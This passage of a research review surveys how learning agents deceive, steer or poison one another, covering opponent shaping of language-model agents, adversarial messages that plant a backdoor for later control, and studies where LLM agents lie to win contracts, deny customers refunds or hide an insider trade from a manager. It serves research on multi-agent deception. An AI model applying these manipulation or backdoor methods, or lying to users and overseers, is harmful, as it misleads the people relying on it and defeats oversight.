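If the guard follows seven times in eight, the thief gains nothing by bluffing and is held to 0.875. The thief can also guarantee this much on average by choosing the first building at random, so that the visit reveals nothing. A guard that expects bluffs therefore does better than one that believes everything or learns nothing, but it can't reduce the thief's average to the 0.833 that a reliably honest thief would earn.

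Larger problems are harder because the defender can't update its beliefs by Bayes' rule without knowing the attacker's strategy, which determines how often an attacker with each possible goal would take the action the defender sees. Zhang and colleagues instead solve a second, related game in which the defender keeps one running number for each possible goal and needs to see only the attacker's actions. They compute approximate solutions for both sides.

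Zhang and colleagues tested this on simulated attacks on computer networks, with ten possible goals and 20 random networks of each size. Attackers earned less against these defenders than against defenders that had learned a goal from past attacks. Because the past goal generally differed from the current one, this is mostly evidence that continuing to learn helps, and weaker evidence that expecting deception does. They suggest that attackers can't deceive indefinitely, because they must eventually pursue their real goal.

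### How much each demonstrator gives up

These demonstrators pay for deception in different ways, so their sacrifices don't reduce to a single scale.

| Demonstrator | What it gives up by misleading |
|---|---|
| Labeller (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | Nothing |
| Person taking turns with a robot (Fickinger and colleagues) | At least the gap between the best and second-best options, on every misleading turn |
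| Radar hiding its utility (Krishnamurthy) | A little performance across its responses |
| Traveller hiding a destination (Liu and colleagues) | A longer route, sometimes more than four times as long |
| Bluffing thief (Zhang and colleagues) | Half of the first round's expected reward |

The radar loses little by misleading the adversary because it can adjust its responses by tiny amounts. The traveller can move only in whole steps and the thief has only two buildings to choose from, so neither can be just slightly misleading. However, the radar's loss continues for as long as the adversary watches, whereas the thief's occurs only once.

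A learner's designer can change how much some demonstrators lose by misleading it. Labellers have something to lose if they must act out their preferences and live with the results for a while. Watching for longer also means that a bluffer loses more by keeping up the bluff. Neither measure would do much against a demonstrator like the radar, which loses so little by misleading that it could continue almost indefinitely.

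## Can an agent steer a learner simply by how it plays?

A learner that shares an environment with other agents adapts to them even if it never tries to copy them. It keeps the actions that earn it the most reward, and those rewards depend on what the other agents do. Another agent can therefore change the learner's policy by changing its own behaviour. It doesn't have to tamper with rewards or transitions, as a poisoning attacker does, so everything the learner observes is real.

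### Forcing a policy through a peer

*Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker that controls one agent, the peer, while another agent learns beside it. The attacker chooses a target policy for the learner, then looks for a way for the peer to play that makes the target the learner's best response by a margin of at least ε. It tries to change the peer's normal behaviour as little as possible, since a large change could reveal the attack.

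They illustrate this with a matching game. The peer plays a or b, and the learner plays a, plays b or does nothing ("no-op"). The learner earns 1 if it matches the peer, 0 if it picks the other letter, and r (between 0 and 1) if it does nothing. The peer normally plays a every time, so the learner does best by playing a too, but the attacker wants the learner to do nothing.

If the peer plays a with probability q, the learner can expect q from playing a and 1 − q from playing b. Doing nothing is better by the required margin only if

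r ≥ max(q, 1 − q) + ε

The larger of q and 1 − q is never below 0.5, so the attack can work only if r is at least 0.5 + ε. The peer also has to randomise, because a learner could match a predictable peer every time and earn 1.

Suppose r is 0.7 and ε is 0.1. Any q from 0.4 to 0.6 works, and the attacker would choose 0.6 because it is closest to the peer's normal behaviour. The learner then earns 0.7 a round instead of 1. If r were 0.55, no value of q would force the learner to do nothing. An attacker that could rewrite rewards would instead raise r to 1.1.

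While the attack lasts, the learner is right that doing nothing is the best response to a peer that mixes its actions in this way. The lesson becomes false only if the peer goes back to always playing *a* after the learner has stopped learning. The learner would then keep earning 0.7 when it could earn 1.

### Why it is hard to tell whether an attack exists

In larger environments, an attacker may struggle even to determine whether its target is achievable. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, so a fast method that always solved it would also solve a large family of problems with no known fast method. Their proof translates a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into an attack problem. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", and solving it means deciding whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true.

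In the matching environment, chance picks a clause, the peer picks one of its three parts, and the learner then either follows the target policy or deviates from it. If the peer picked "x", following leads to a place where the peer controls the reward, and deviating brings a safe reward of 1. If the peer picked "not x", deviating leads to that same place, and following brings 0. The peer can set the reward there above 1, which means x is true, or below 0, which means x is false. The learner therefore follows the target after "x" only if the peer has made x true, and after "not x" only if it has made x false.

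The peer's policy depends on where the agents are but not on how they got there. It has to treat x the same way whichever clause came first, so it can't rely on "x" in one clause and "not x" in another. It can force the target policy only if the puzzle has a solution.

This result is about the hardest cases. The problem becomes easy to solve if the peer affects only the learner's rewards, not where the learner's actions lead, and the learner keeps visiting every state. Mohammadi and colleagues also found working attacks in several small simulations. In one, the learner and the peer each chose left or right, and the learner gained 5 points when they matched and lost 5 when they didn't. By default, the peer always went left, but the attacker wanted the learner to always go right. In another, the learner restocked a warehouse while the peer generated the demand, and the attacker wanted the learner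 to top up the stock to seven items.

Each task has an obvious attack, such as always going right or always demanding seven items. The researchers' search method found attacks that departed less from the peer's normal behaviour than these did. It changed the peer's policy in small steps and, after each step, recalculated how often the agents would visit each state. A version that took large steps was much less reliable in the warehouse. Attacks became harder when the attacker needed a larger margin or when the peer behaved normally part of the time, and in some cases the search found none.

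In a further test with neural networks, the learner earned more the closer it got to a goal, and the attacker wanted it to stop short. The peer could block the learner's way on a line but not on a plane, where the learner lost points for coming too close to it. Mohammadi and colleagues trained five peers for each setting of the attack and then trained five new learners against each peer. When they gave enough weight to the attacker's goal, the new learners ended up closer to the target policy than learners that faced a random or hand-coded peer. The attack therefore doesn't depend on one particular learner's history, though it did require knowing what the learner was rewarded for.

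### Anticipating the learner's next update

That attacker chooses a policy in advance and lets the learner adapt to it. Opponent shaping is a more flexible approach, in which an agent chooses how to play by considering how learning updates will change the other agent's policy. The best-known early method is Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018.

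An ordinary learner with policy parameters θ₁ adjusts them to increase its payoff V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if the other agent's parameters θ₂ were fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the update the other agent is about to make. That update depends on how the LOLA agent plays, so the agent can take some credit for it.

Suppose a player gives an amount of help x and the learner gives back an amount y. The player earns 2y − x²/2 and the learner earns xy − y²/2, so the learner's best reply to x is y = x. An ordinary player treats y as fixed, which makes helping only reduce its own payoff, so it stops helping and both end up with nothing.

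Now suppose that each update moves y a tenth of the way towards x. A LOLA player takes into account that one more unit of help will raise y by 0.1 at the next update, which adds 0.2 to its own payoff. It therefore raises x to 0.2, where giving slightly more help would lose it as much as it gained. The learner gradually matches this, and the player earns 0.38. A player that looked ahead to the end of the learner's adaptation would choose x = 2 and earn 2. The learner would also earn 2, so such steering can help both sides.

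*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) lists among LOLA's limitations that it looks only one update ahead. LOLA also requires knowledge of the other agent's learning rule and relies on derivatives that are hard to estimate accurately. A later method, M-FOS, treats a series of episodes, with the other agent updating between them, as one long game. Its outer agent learns how to set the policy of an inner agent that plays the episodes. SHAPER combines the outer and inner agents in a single network with a memory that lasts from one episode to the next.

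### Shaping language-model agents

Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted this approach to language models. The shaper and its opponent were both copies of Gemma 2, a small open model with two billion parameters, and each move was a single word or letter. The opponent updated its parameters after every episode of 20 rounds, using only data from that episode. The shaper updated after five episodes, to increase its total payoff over all of them. Its prompt also included a running count of past outcomes, which showed how the opponent's behaviour was changing.

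They used four standard games:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, both players earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the other earns 0.
- In matching pennies, one player wins 1 from the other if their coins match and loses 1 if they don't.
- In chicken, both earn 2 if they swerve and lose 5 if they go straight. If only one goes straight, that player earns 3 and the other earns 1.
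- In the stag hunt, both earn 4 if they hunt the stag and 1 if they hunt hares. A player who hunts hares while the other hunts the stag earns 3, and the other earns 0.

They also tried a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the shaper earned 6 for mutual cooperation. Average payoffs per round after training were as follows:

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
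| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, shaper rewarded for cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while so that the opponent would keep cooperating, and finally reduced it to almost nothing. The opponent went on cooperating, although it could have earned ten times as much by always defecting.

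The opponent's starting policy made little difference to the outcome. Garcia Segura and colleagues chose labels for the moves so that the opponent started out cooperating about 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma, it ended up scoring 0.01, 0.04 and 0.07 respectively. These differences are within the margin of error, although the shaper had to cooperate for longer against less cooperative opponents. In chicken, opponents that started out swerving more often scored slightly less, at 1.00 compared with 1.05. Matching pennies showed no such pattern. The researchers trained a new shaper for each opponent and often adjusted its training settings, so these results don't show that a single shaper would work against all of them.

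The shaper's extra information alone did not explain its success. An ordinary learner given a count of the outcomes so far in the current episode still earned 1.00 in the prisoner's dilemma and about zero in matching pennies. In chicken, it averaged 2.60 with one set of labels for the opponent's moves and 1.00 with another, because the labels changed how the opponent started.

These tests used one small model in games with two moves, and the opponents were poor learners by the standards of game theory. In matching pennies, a player can avoid losing on average by tossing a coin, so an opponent that loses almost every round must have become very predictable. Some learning algorithms have stronger guarantees, which limit what a shaper can gain.

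### What a patient player can gain from a no-regret learner

In a repeated game, a no-regret learner is judged against the best single action it could have played against the same moves by the other player. Game theorists compare what a player can earn against such a learner to the Stackelberg value, which is the most the player could earn by committing to a mixture of actions and letting the other player best respond.

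A patient player can secure roughly this value against any no-regret learner by playing the same mixture in every round. Suppose the mixture makes one response better for the learner than any other by at least 0.1 a round. Each time the learner chooses a different response, it adds at least 0.1 to its expected regret. If its total regret after 10,000 rounds is 100, it can have chosen other responses in at most about 1,000 of them, and the share of such rounds shrinks as the game goes on. The player may have to adjust its mixture slightly to break ties, which usually lowers its payoff very little.

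A player can sometimes do much better by changing its play over time. Deng, Schneider and Sivan showed this in 2019 for learners that favour whichever action has the best record so far, as many standard no-regret algorithms do. In the following game, based on one of theirs, the first number in each cell is the player's payoff and the second is the learner's.

| | Learner plays X | Learner plays Y | Learner plays Z |
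|---|---|---|---|
| Player plays A | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Player plays B | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The player wants to play B while the learner plays Z, but if it commits to B, the learner will respond with Y. To make Z as good as Y for the learner, the player has to play A at least half the time, and its average payoff from Z is then at best 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

Suppose the player instead plays A for 500 rounds, then B for 500. The learner always picks the action that would have earned it the most so far.

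| Rounds | Player plays | X's total at the end | Y's total at the end | Z's total at the end | Learner plays | Player earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | A | 50 | −500 | 0 | X | 0 |
| 501–550 | B | 0 | −450 | 0 | X | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | B | −450 | 0 | 0 | Z | 900 |

The player earns 0.9 a round instead of 0 by making Y look so bad in the first half of the game that Y's record doesn't recover until the game is over. The learner earns 50 from X at first and then loses it, for a total of 0. No single action would have earned it more over the whole game, so it has no regret, even though it spent 450 rounds on Z when Y would have earned it 1 each round.

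Swap regret detects this mistake by measuring how much more the learner would have earned if it could go back and replace each action with another of its choice, such as playing Y in every round where it played Z. A learner has no swap regret if this figure, averaged over all rounds, approaches zero. Here the average is 0.45 a round.

Deng and colleagues proved that a player can't do better than the Stackelberg value in the long run against a learner with no swap regret. Over the rounds in which the learner played Z, the player used some average mixture of A and B. Because the learner has no swap regret, Z must have been about as good a response to that mixture as any other action. The player therefore earned no more in those rounds than it could have earned by committing to that mixture from the start. The same is true of the rounds in which the learner played X or Y, so it is true of the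 whole game.

When a learner has only two actions, ordinary no-regret guarantees are enough to limit a shaper to roughly the Stackelberg value, because the only possible swap is to replace one action with the other throughout. All the games that Garcia Segura and colleagues used have two actions. The Stackelberg value of a single round is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma, 0 in matching pennies, 3 in chicken and 4 in the stag hunt. Their shaper earned far more than this in the first two games, which a no-regret opponent would have prevented. In chicken and the stag hunt it earned almost exactly the Stackelberg value, so a no-regret opponent would not have protected against it.

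This protection can also be a disadvantage. Defecting always scores higher within a round of the prisoner's dilemma, so a no-regret learner ends up defecting almost all the time. The opponent of the shaper that was rewarded for cooperation scored 2.86 per round, but a no-regret learner facing the same shaper would have scored about 1.

The player's guarantee is weaker when there are several learners, because they also respond to one another. Suppose two learners each earn 1 if they choose the same side, left or right, and the player earns 1 only if both choose left. Both choosing right is just as stable as both choosing left, so the player could earn 1 but can't count on earning anything. Learners without swap regret still settle into behaviour in which none of them could gain by swapping actions, but there may be many such patterns. Mohammadi and colleagues expect similar difficulties for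 their attacker, but suggest it might be able to exploit conflicts between the learners.

### Are imitators easier prey?

In *Rage against the machines*, Duersch, Kolb and colleagues had people play repeatedly against computers that followed one of five learning rules, without telling participants which. The rules were imitation, reinforcement, trial and error, the best response to the opponent's behaviour, and fictitious play, which responds to the average of everything the opponent has done so far. Participants often tried to influence the computer's later behaviour to their own advantage. All the rules were open to exploitation except imitation, even though an agent that simply copies successful behaviour might seem especially easy to exploit.

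The game was a Cournot duopoly, in which two firms choose how much to produce and a larger total lowers the price. Suppose the price is 12 minus total output and production costs nothing. If a person and an imitator each produce 3 units, the price is 6 and each earns 18. If the person produces 4 units instead, the price falls to 5, and the person earns 20 while the imitator earns 15. The imitator then copies the higher output, and each earns 16. If the person goes back to 3 units, the person earns 15 and the imitator earns 20, so the imitator stays at 4. Compared with both staying at 3 units, the person gains 2 in one round and loses at least 2 in every later round.

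*Unbeatable imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2012) works out when it is safe for a player to imitate its opponent. Under the paper's "imitate-if-better" rule, a player copies the opponent's last action only if the opponent earned more in that round, and otherwise repeats its own. In symmetric two-player games, where both players have the same options and payoffs, an opponent can keep beating the imitator indefinitely only if the game contains a generalised version of rock-paper-scissors, which is a set of actions where each action earns less than some other action in the set when the two meet.

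In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent wins every round by beating rock with paper, waiting for the imitator to copy paper, beating that with scissors, and so on. Without such a cycle, each win moves the imitator to an action that is harder to beat, and the opponent eventually runs out of ways to win. Games with only two actions have no such cycles. *Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010, an earlier version) lists many other games in which even a very clever opponent can't beat an imitator by much, including price competition, public goods games and arms races.

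An imitator would have done much better than the language model in the prisoner's dilemma. If it started by cooperating against an opponent that always defected, it would lose the first round by 4 points to 0 and then defect as well. After 20 rounds it would trail 23 to 19. At the averages Garcia Segura and colleagues report, the shaper would have beaten its opponent by about 79 to 2.

The deception in the two-route example would also fail. Suppose the imitator is already on the short route when the demonstrator takes the long one. The demonstrator earns 6 and the imitator earns 10, so the imitator stays where it is. This protection depends on seeing the other agent's payoff and comparing it with one's own, and a behaviour clone does neither.

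An imitator that is hard to beat can still be harmed. In the stag hunt, an opponent can switch to hunting hares and earn 3 that round while the imitator earns 0. The imitator then copies it, and both earn 1 a round from then on instead of 4. The opponent can't undo this by going back to the stag, because it would earn less than the imitator and the imitator would not follow. An opponent willing to lose as much itself could therefore harm the imitator with a single move.

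The result also covers only two players. Ueda (2025) notes that outcomes in the same market games depend on whom an agent imitates.

### When a rival can see the learner's experiments

The limits on what a player can gain from a no-regret learner usually assume that the player can't see the learner's random choices in advance. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda, 2026) shows what can happen when some of this information leaks.

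Some learners see only their own results and have to discover by experiment which way to change their actions. At each step, the learner shifts its action by a small random amount, observes the result, and moves its policy towards the shifts that worked well. A rival that receives a hint about the shift can make a matching one. The learner then attributes the combined effect of both shifts to its own shift.

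In the same market, without deception, the two firms settle at 4 units each. The learner sometimes tries 4.1 units and sometimes 3.9, and earns 15.99 either way, so it has no reason to change its output. Now suppose the rival shifts its output in the same direction, by half as much.

| Learner tries | Rival produces | Price | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 4.05 | 3.85 | 15.785 |
| 3.9 | 3.95 | 4.15 | 16.185 |

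Producing less now seems more profitable to the learner, so it cuts its output, and the rival, which learns from its own separate experiments, expands. They settle at 3 units for the learner and 4.5 for the rival, earning 13.5 and 20.25 respectively. The learner would earn more by producing 3.75 units, but it can no longer tell this from its experiments. The rival earns more than its Stackelberg value of 18, which it could secure by openly committing to 6 units.

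In general, the slope that the learner estimates is, on average, close to

true slope + c · Γ · (effect of the rival's action on the learner's result)

Here c is how strongly the rival responds to the hint, and Γ measures how closely the hint tracks the learner's shift. Making the experiments smaller doesn't remove the error. The hint can be noisy or arrive only some of the time. A rival that intercepts half as many hints has half the effect at the same c.

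Tang and colleagues prove that learning still converges under these conditions, but close to a different steady state, which they call the deceptive Nash equilibrium. Learning would therefore look normal to the learner. The deception can change where learning ends up only if the rival's action affects the learner's result, and it can benefit the rival only if the learner's action also affects the rival's result. The rival can't push the learner indefinitely, because convergence is no longer guaranteed if c is too large, and larger values also make learning less precise.

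In the simulation, two players divided demand between two shared resources, and the rival received a noisy hint about the learner's random shift in three rounds out of four. The rival ended up about 14 per cent better off than at the normal equilibrium, and the learner about 17 per cent worse off. The effect disappeared when the hint arrived one round late, when the learner drew a new random shift after the leak, or when it privately reversed the direction of its shift half the time. The attack therefore depends on information about the experiment the learner is running in the current round.

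## How do deceptive signals arise between learning agents?

A light or a message usually matters only if other agents have learned to respond to it, unlike a change in a firm's output, which directly affects its rival's income. In a series of robot experiments from Lausanne, deceptive signals developed from lights that had at first conveyed accurate information by accident.

### Robots that hid their food

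*Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007) simulated colonies of ten robots in a square arena three metres wide, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. The food and poison both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. Every twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost one if it was at the poison. Each robot could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. Only eight robots could feed at once, so a robot that attracted others risked losing its place at the food.

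The robots did not learn during their lifetimes. Each had 30 genes, initially random, that determined how it reacted to what it sensed. The researchers bred 100 colonies for 500 generations. Each colony consisted of either ten clones or ten unrelated robots. The parents of each generation were either the best fifth of all robots or robots drawn from the best fifth of colonies. The researchers ran each of the four combinations 20 times and compared the results with colonies that had no working blue lights.

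| | Parents are the best robots | Parents come from the best colonies |
|---|---|---|
| Clones | Lights improved performance | Lights improved performance |
| Unrelated robots | Lights reduced performance | Lights improved performance |

A robot that leads its clones to food helps pass on its own genes. When whole colonies compete, it also benefits from its colony's success. Unrelated robots that competed individually had neither reason to lead others to food. They tended to light up far from the food, yet in 17 of 20 runs they were still attracted to blue light. The evolved controllers behaved the same way in real robots as in simulation.

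### Why some information kept leaking

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) first made unrelated robots flash blue light at random. As the robots got better at finding food, they gathered around it, so more of their light came from near the food. After nine generations, they had evolved to approach blue light.

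The researchers then let the use of the lights evolve too. To measure how much the lights revealed, they ranked the four quarters of each robot's view by how much blue light it saw there, and recorded how often the food was in each. The measure was

I = (H_max − H) / H_max

where H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the food's position among the four quarters. It is 0 if the food is equally often in all four and 1 if it is always in the same one. It peaked at about 0.12 in generation 16. That is what it would be if the food were in the brightest quarter 52 per cent of the time and equally often in each of the others. It then fell steeply for about 30 generations, because robots that lit up near the food drew a crowd and left fewer descendants.

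However, signalling near the food never stopped entirely. As the lights revealed less, robots responded to them less. A robot that lit up near the food then lost little by doing so, and selection became too weak to remove the remaining signallers. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of robots never lit up near the food, but 11.2 per cent did so more than half the time they were there. Lowering the mutation rate cut signalling near the food by a third, but the lights revealed as much as before because more robots reached the food.

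A robot that turns off its light at the food is suppressing information, while one that lights up elsewhere and draws others away is misdirecting them. Suppression can leave a robot that watches the lights no better off than one that can't see them, but misdirection can leave it worse off. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010) included this comparison in a later study, *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*. They bred groups of eight robots with five levels of relatedness, and also bred groups that were blind to blue light. The blind groups show how robots use their lights when no other robot can respond.

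Among robots that could see the lights, closer relatives gave more reliable signals (correlation 0.58). Unrelated robots gave less reliable signals than blind ones, so being seen by others changed how they signalled. They also collected less food. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to suppression, but blind robots get no information from the lights either. It seems more likely that the lights sometimes misled the robots that could see them.

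How often robots used their lights was a poor indicator of how reliable the signals were. The links between relatedness, reliability and performance were similar when robots lost points for using their lights.

### Rewarding an agent for misleading others

The robots evolved to mislead others without any reward for doing so. Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, added such a reward to a game called Rescue the General. Four blue players try to drag a general to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red player tries to find and shoot the general, and one green player harvests trees. Only red can see which team other players belong to, so the others have to judge this by how players move and shoot.

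The researchers call their method Bayesian belief manipulation. It assumes that an observer knows how each role tends to behave and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. When a red player takes action a, the observer's belief that it is red changes by a factor of

ρ = π_red(a) / Σ π_z(a) P(z)

Here π_z(a) is the probability that a player with role z would take the action in that situation, and P(z) is the observer's belief, before seeing the action, that the player has that role. Red receives a bonus of −log ρ, which is positive if the action lowers the observer's belief that it is red.

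Suppose a blue player thinks another player is red with probability 0.2, green with probability 0.2 and blue with probability 0.6. The other player then steps towards some trees. A green player would do this half the time, and a red or blue player a tenth of the time. The overall probability of the step is 0.18, so ρ is 0.1/0.18, or 0.56. The blue player's belief that the other player is red falls to 0.11, and red's bonus is 0.59. Red gains almost nothing by trying to fool an observer that already knows its role, because the observer's belief would barely change.

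To calculate the bonus, red has to estimate what the observer has seen. Shooting towards the general looks suspicious only to a player who thinks red knows the general is there. During training, each agent therefore learned to predict what the others would predict about it, using their actual predictions as feedback. The agents didn't need this part of their networks after training.

Blue players assigned an average probability of 0.617 to other players' true roles when red had trained with the bonus, and 0.707 when it had not. A blue player that knew only how many players each team had would average 0.659. However, the confidence intervals overlap, and each condition had only four training runs.

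Misleading blue about its role helped red only a little, raising its average score from −8.71 to −7.21. Aitchison and colleagues don't report win rates, but red gets 10 for a win, −10 for a loss and 5 if time runs out, so it must have lost 91 to 94 per cent of games without the bonus and 81 to 86 per cent with it.

Red didn't learn to deceive without the bonus, although its interests were directly opposed to blue's. The researchers suggest that deception may have been less useful than they expected, or too hard to discover. A convincing disguise takes a long sequence of moves, whereas a robot only has to switch a light on or off. The green player, however, became more deceptive without any bonus. The researchers suspect that red was pretending to be green, which made blue hostile to green players and gave green a reason to hide its role.

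### Messages that interfere with learning

An agent can also use messages to damage another agent's learning without giving it any false information. In *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2023), an adversary can only add a message to what the learner observes. The message doesn't hide anything from the learner, and it doesn't affect the learner's rewards or where its actions lead. The adversary can't see the learner's actions or parameters, and it must always send the same message in the same state throughout the learner's training.

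Lu and colleagues prove that such messages can't influence a learner that keeps a separate table entry for every combination of state and message, provided its initial policy is the same for every message. Each update changes only one entry in the table. A neural network uses many of the same parameters in every state, so learning about one state also changes what it does in others. The adversary chooses its messages to exploit this.

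Suppose a learner estimates a state's value as a weight for that state plus a shared weight times the message it receives. State A is worth 1, state B is worth −1, and all weights start at zero. The adversary sends the message 3 in both states. When the learner visits A, its estimate is too low by 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, it raises A's weight by 0.1 and the shared weight by 0.3. Its estimate for A is now correct, at 0.1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1, but its estimate for B has risen to 0.9. When it visits B and corrects that estimate, its estimate for A falls to −0.71.

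If the message in state B had been −3, the visit to A would instead have moved the estimate for B to −0.9, which is nearly right. Messages can therefore help a learner in the same way they can harm it.

The researchers tested harmful and helpful messages on neural networks learning to balance a pole, swing up a pendulum, move a robot arm and play a small version of Breakout. Harmful messages made the networks learn much less well than random or blank ones, and helpful messages sped up learning. In the pole-balancing task, harmful messages made updates from earlier and later parts of an episode conflict, while helpful messages made them reinforce each other. The messages could slow down a learner that is guaranteed to find the best policy in any environment, but it would still find that policy.

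The adversary could also prepare a learner for later control. In the robot-arm task, it sent messages during training to create a backdoor, then sent others after training to steer the arm to a target the adversary chose instead of the arm's own target. This worked almost as well as training an agent directly to reach the adversary's target, even though the adversary had never practised on that learner.

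To find good messages for the adversary to send in the pole-balancing task, the researchers first trained more than eight million other learners from scratch. This took only two hours on four graphics processors, but the adversary needs an accurate simulation of the task and the learner's training method. An alternative adversary that adapted during the learner's training had fewer restrictions but did worse because it didn't plan for the learner's long-term development, and the learner eventually ignored its messages.

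### Agents that pay one another

Chelărescu reviews a system by Yang and colleagues in which each agent learns from the environment's reward plus any rewards that other agents give it. Each agent also learns which behaviour to reward in the others. Rewards between agents can help them cooperate, for instance by stopping them from exhausting a shared resource.

Payments between agents could be used to exploit an agent that treats them like any other reward. Suppose an agent earns 5 a round by picking apples and 3 by resting. If another agent pays it 2.5 a round to rest, it will learn to rest, because resting then brings in 5.5. The payer benefits if the apples left for it are worth more than 2.5. If payments aren't deducted from its own reward, it benefits from any apples it gains. In experiments by Lupu and Precup, the most successful arrangement did deduct payments from the payer's reward.

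Whether the agent that rests is worse off depends on what the payments are worth. If they are as valuable as apples, it gains 0.5 a round and has accepted a fair offer. If they affect its training but have no value to its owner, it loses 2 a round.

Chelărescu describes no experiment in which an agent learned to exploit others like this, so the danger is plausible but not demonstrated. Most of the experiments in the review used identical or very similar agents, which had little incentive to exploit one another. The nearest evidence comes from Hughes and colleagues, who found that agents given a guilt-like penalty for earning more than others could be exploited by agents without it.

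### Persuasion without lying

Work on language models covers both persuasion and deception. In Bayesian persuasion, a model from economics, a sender commits in advance to a rule for what it will reveal, and the receiver knows the rule. Suppose a third of a professor's students are strong, and an employer hires anyone who is at least 50 per cent likely to be strong. If the professor recommends every strong student and half of the weak ones, half of the recommended students are strong, so the employer hires them all. Two thirds of the students then get jobs, compared with one third if the professor had recommended only the strong ones. The professor has influenced the employer without giving it a mistaken estimate of the odds.

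*Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the choice between "recommend" and "don't recommend" with full letters written by a language model, and a second model played the employer. The method repeatedly searches for a better prompt for each model, given how the other has been behaving. It reproduced the standard results for simple cases and found effective persuasion strategies in longer conversations. Because the method optimised the sender to persuade, its success doesn't show that language models would do this on their own.

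### Language models that lie to win

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents competed for contracts in 50 simulated scenarios. Each bidder knew its own abilities, but the client saw only what the bidders claimed. After a contest, a bidder reviewed it and rewrote its own instructions. The table shows results for bidders that had no explicit permission to deceive.

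| Bidder | Contracts won, before and after | Turns containing deception, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8%, 44% | 52%, 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4%, 20% | 40%, 60% |
| Kimi-K2 | 2%, 32% | 44%, 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6%, 48% | 64%, 78% |
| Grok-4 | 10%, 40% | 36%, 48% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 4%, 36% | 54%, 70% |

Ying and colleagues conclude that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, but the bidders revised their instructions only once, which is not enough to show stability. At least 84 per cent of sessions contained a falsehood before any revision. Honest strategies could also win. Gemini won every contract after the researchers guided it towards them, although these bids still contained some false claims. GPT-4o acted as both the client and the judge of what was deceptive.

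A false claim can be an honest mistake, so *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) first asks a customer-service agent a neutral question, such as whether a customer is entitled to a refund. It counts a later false denial as a lie only if the agent answered that question correctly. Across 18 models, agents lied in about 24 to 25 per cent of cases when their instructions gave the company a reason to refuse, and in about 69 per cent when the instructions told them to lie. When not told to lie, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 almost never did, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied more than half the time.

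Agents lied about as often to customers who initially distrusted them as to those who trusted them, but the lies worked much more often on trusting customers. Among the 11 models that lied most readily without being told to, the success rate of lies rose from about 18 per cent with distrustful customers to 58 per cent with trusting ones. The customers were also simulated, so these figures don't show how people would react.

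In a sustainability game described in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents announced whom they would attack on the next turn, if anyone. Their actions didn't match 44 per cent of these announcements when they had no permission to lie, and 65 per cent when they had permission. Some mismatches may come from agents changing their minds, so agents without permission may have lied in less than 44 per cent of their announcements.

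*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) questions whether such experiments show that a model aims to deceive. It discusses a simulation by Scheurer and colleagues in which GPT-4 played a stock trader, acted on an inside tip and then hid this from its manager. The model may have been continuing the story it was given, and once it had written the first concealment, that text influenced what it wrote next. This is a good reason not to infer motives from role-play. The model's motives matter less for the agent that receives the signal, which can be misled either way.

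In most of these simulations, the agent receiving the signals doesn't learn, so they provide little evidence about lasting effects. One exception is *CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026), which simulates 150 blue agents trying to reach destinations in New York and 100 red agents trying to talk them into passing billboards. It retrains both kinds of agent ten times on the results of earlier rounds. The share of blue agents that reached their destination rose from 46.0 per cent to a high of 57.3 per cent, but even in their best round, 70.7 per cent passed a billboard.

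Blue agents rejected more than 90 per cent of direct suggestions to go to a billboard, so most of them must have ended up at one some other way. The measure counts every visit, whether or not a red agent caused it. Sinha and colleagues also asked three language models to rate how well the blue agents resisted manipulation, but the ratings agreed poorly (0.204, where 1 is perfect agreement). It is therefore unclear how much of the problem persuasion caused.

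### With and without a reward for deceiving

| Behaviour | What the training, selection or instructions favoured |
|---|---|
| Unrelated robots concealing food | Time spent at food |
| Green player hiding its role | Harvesting trees |
| Bidders making false claims | Winning contracts |
| Service agents denying refunds without orders to lie | Saving the company money |
| Red player disguising itself | Misleading others, through a bonus |
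| Adversary sending harmful messages | Harming or controlling the learner |
| Language model writing persuasive letters | Persuading the receiver |
| Red agents steering others to billboards | Diverting others, by assignment |

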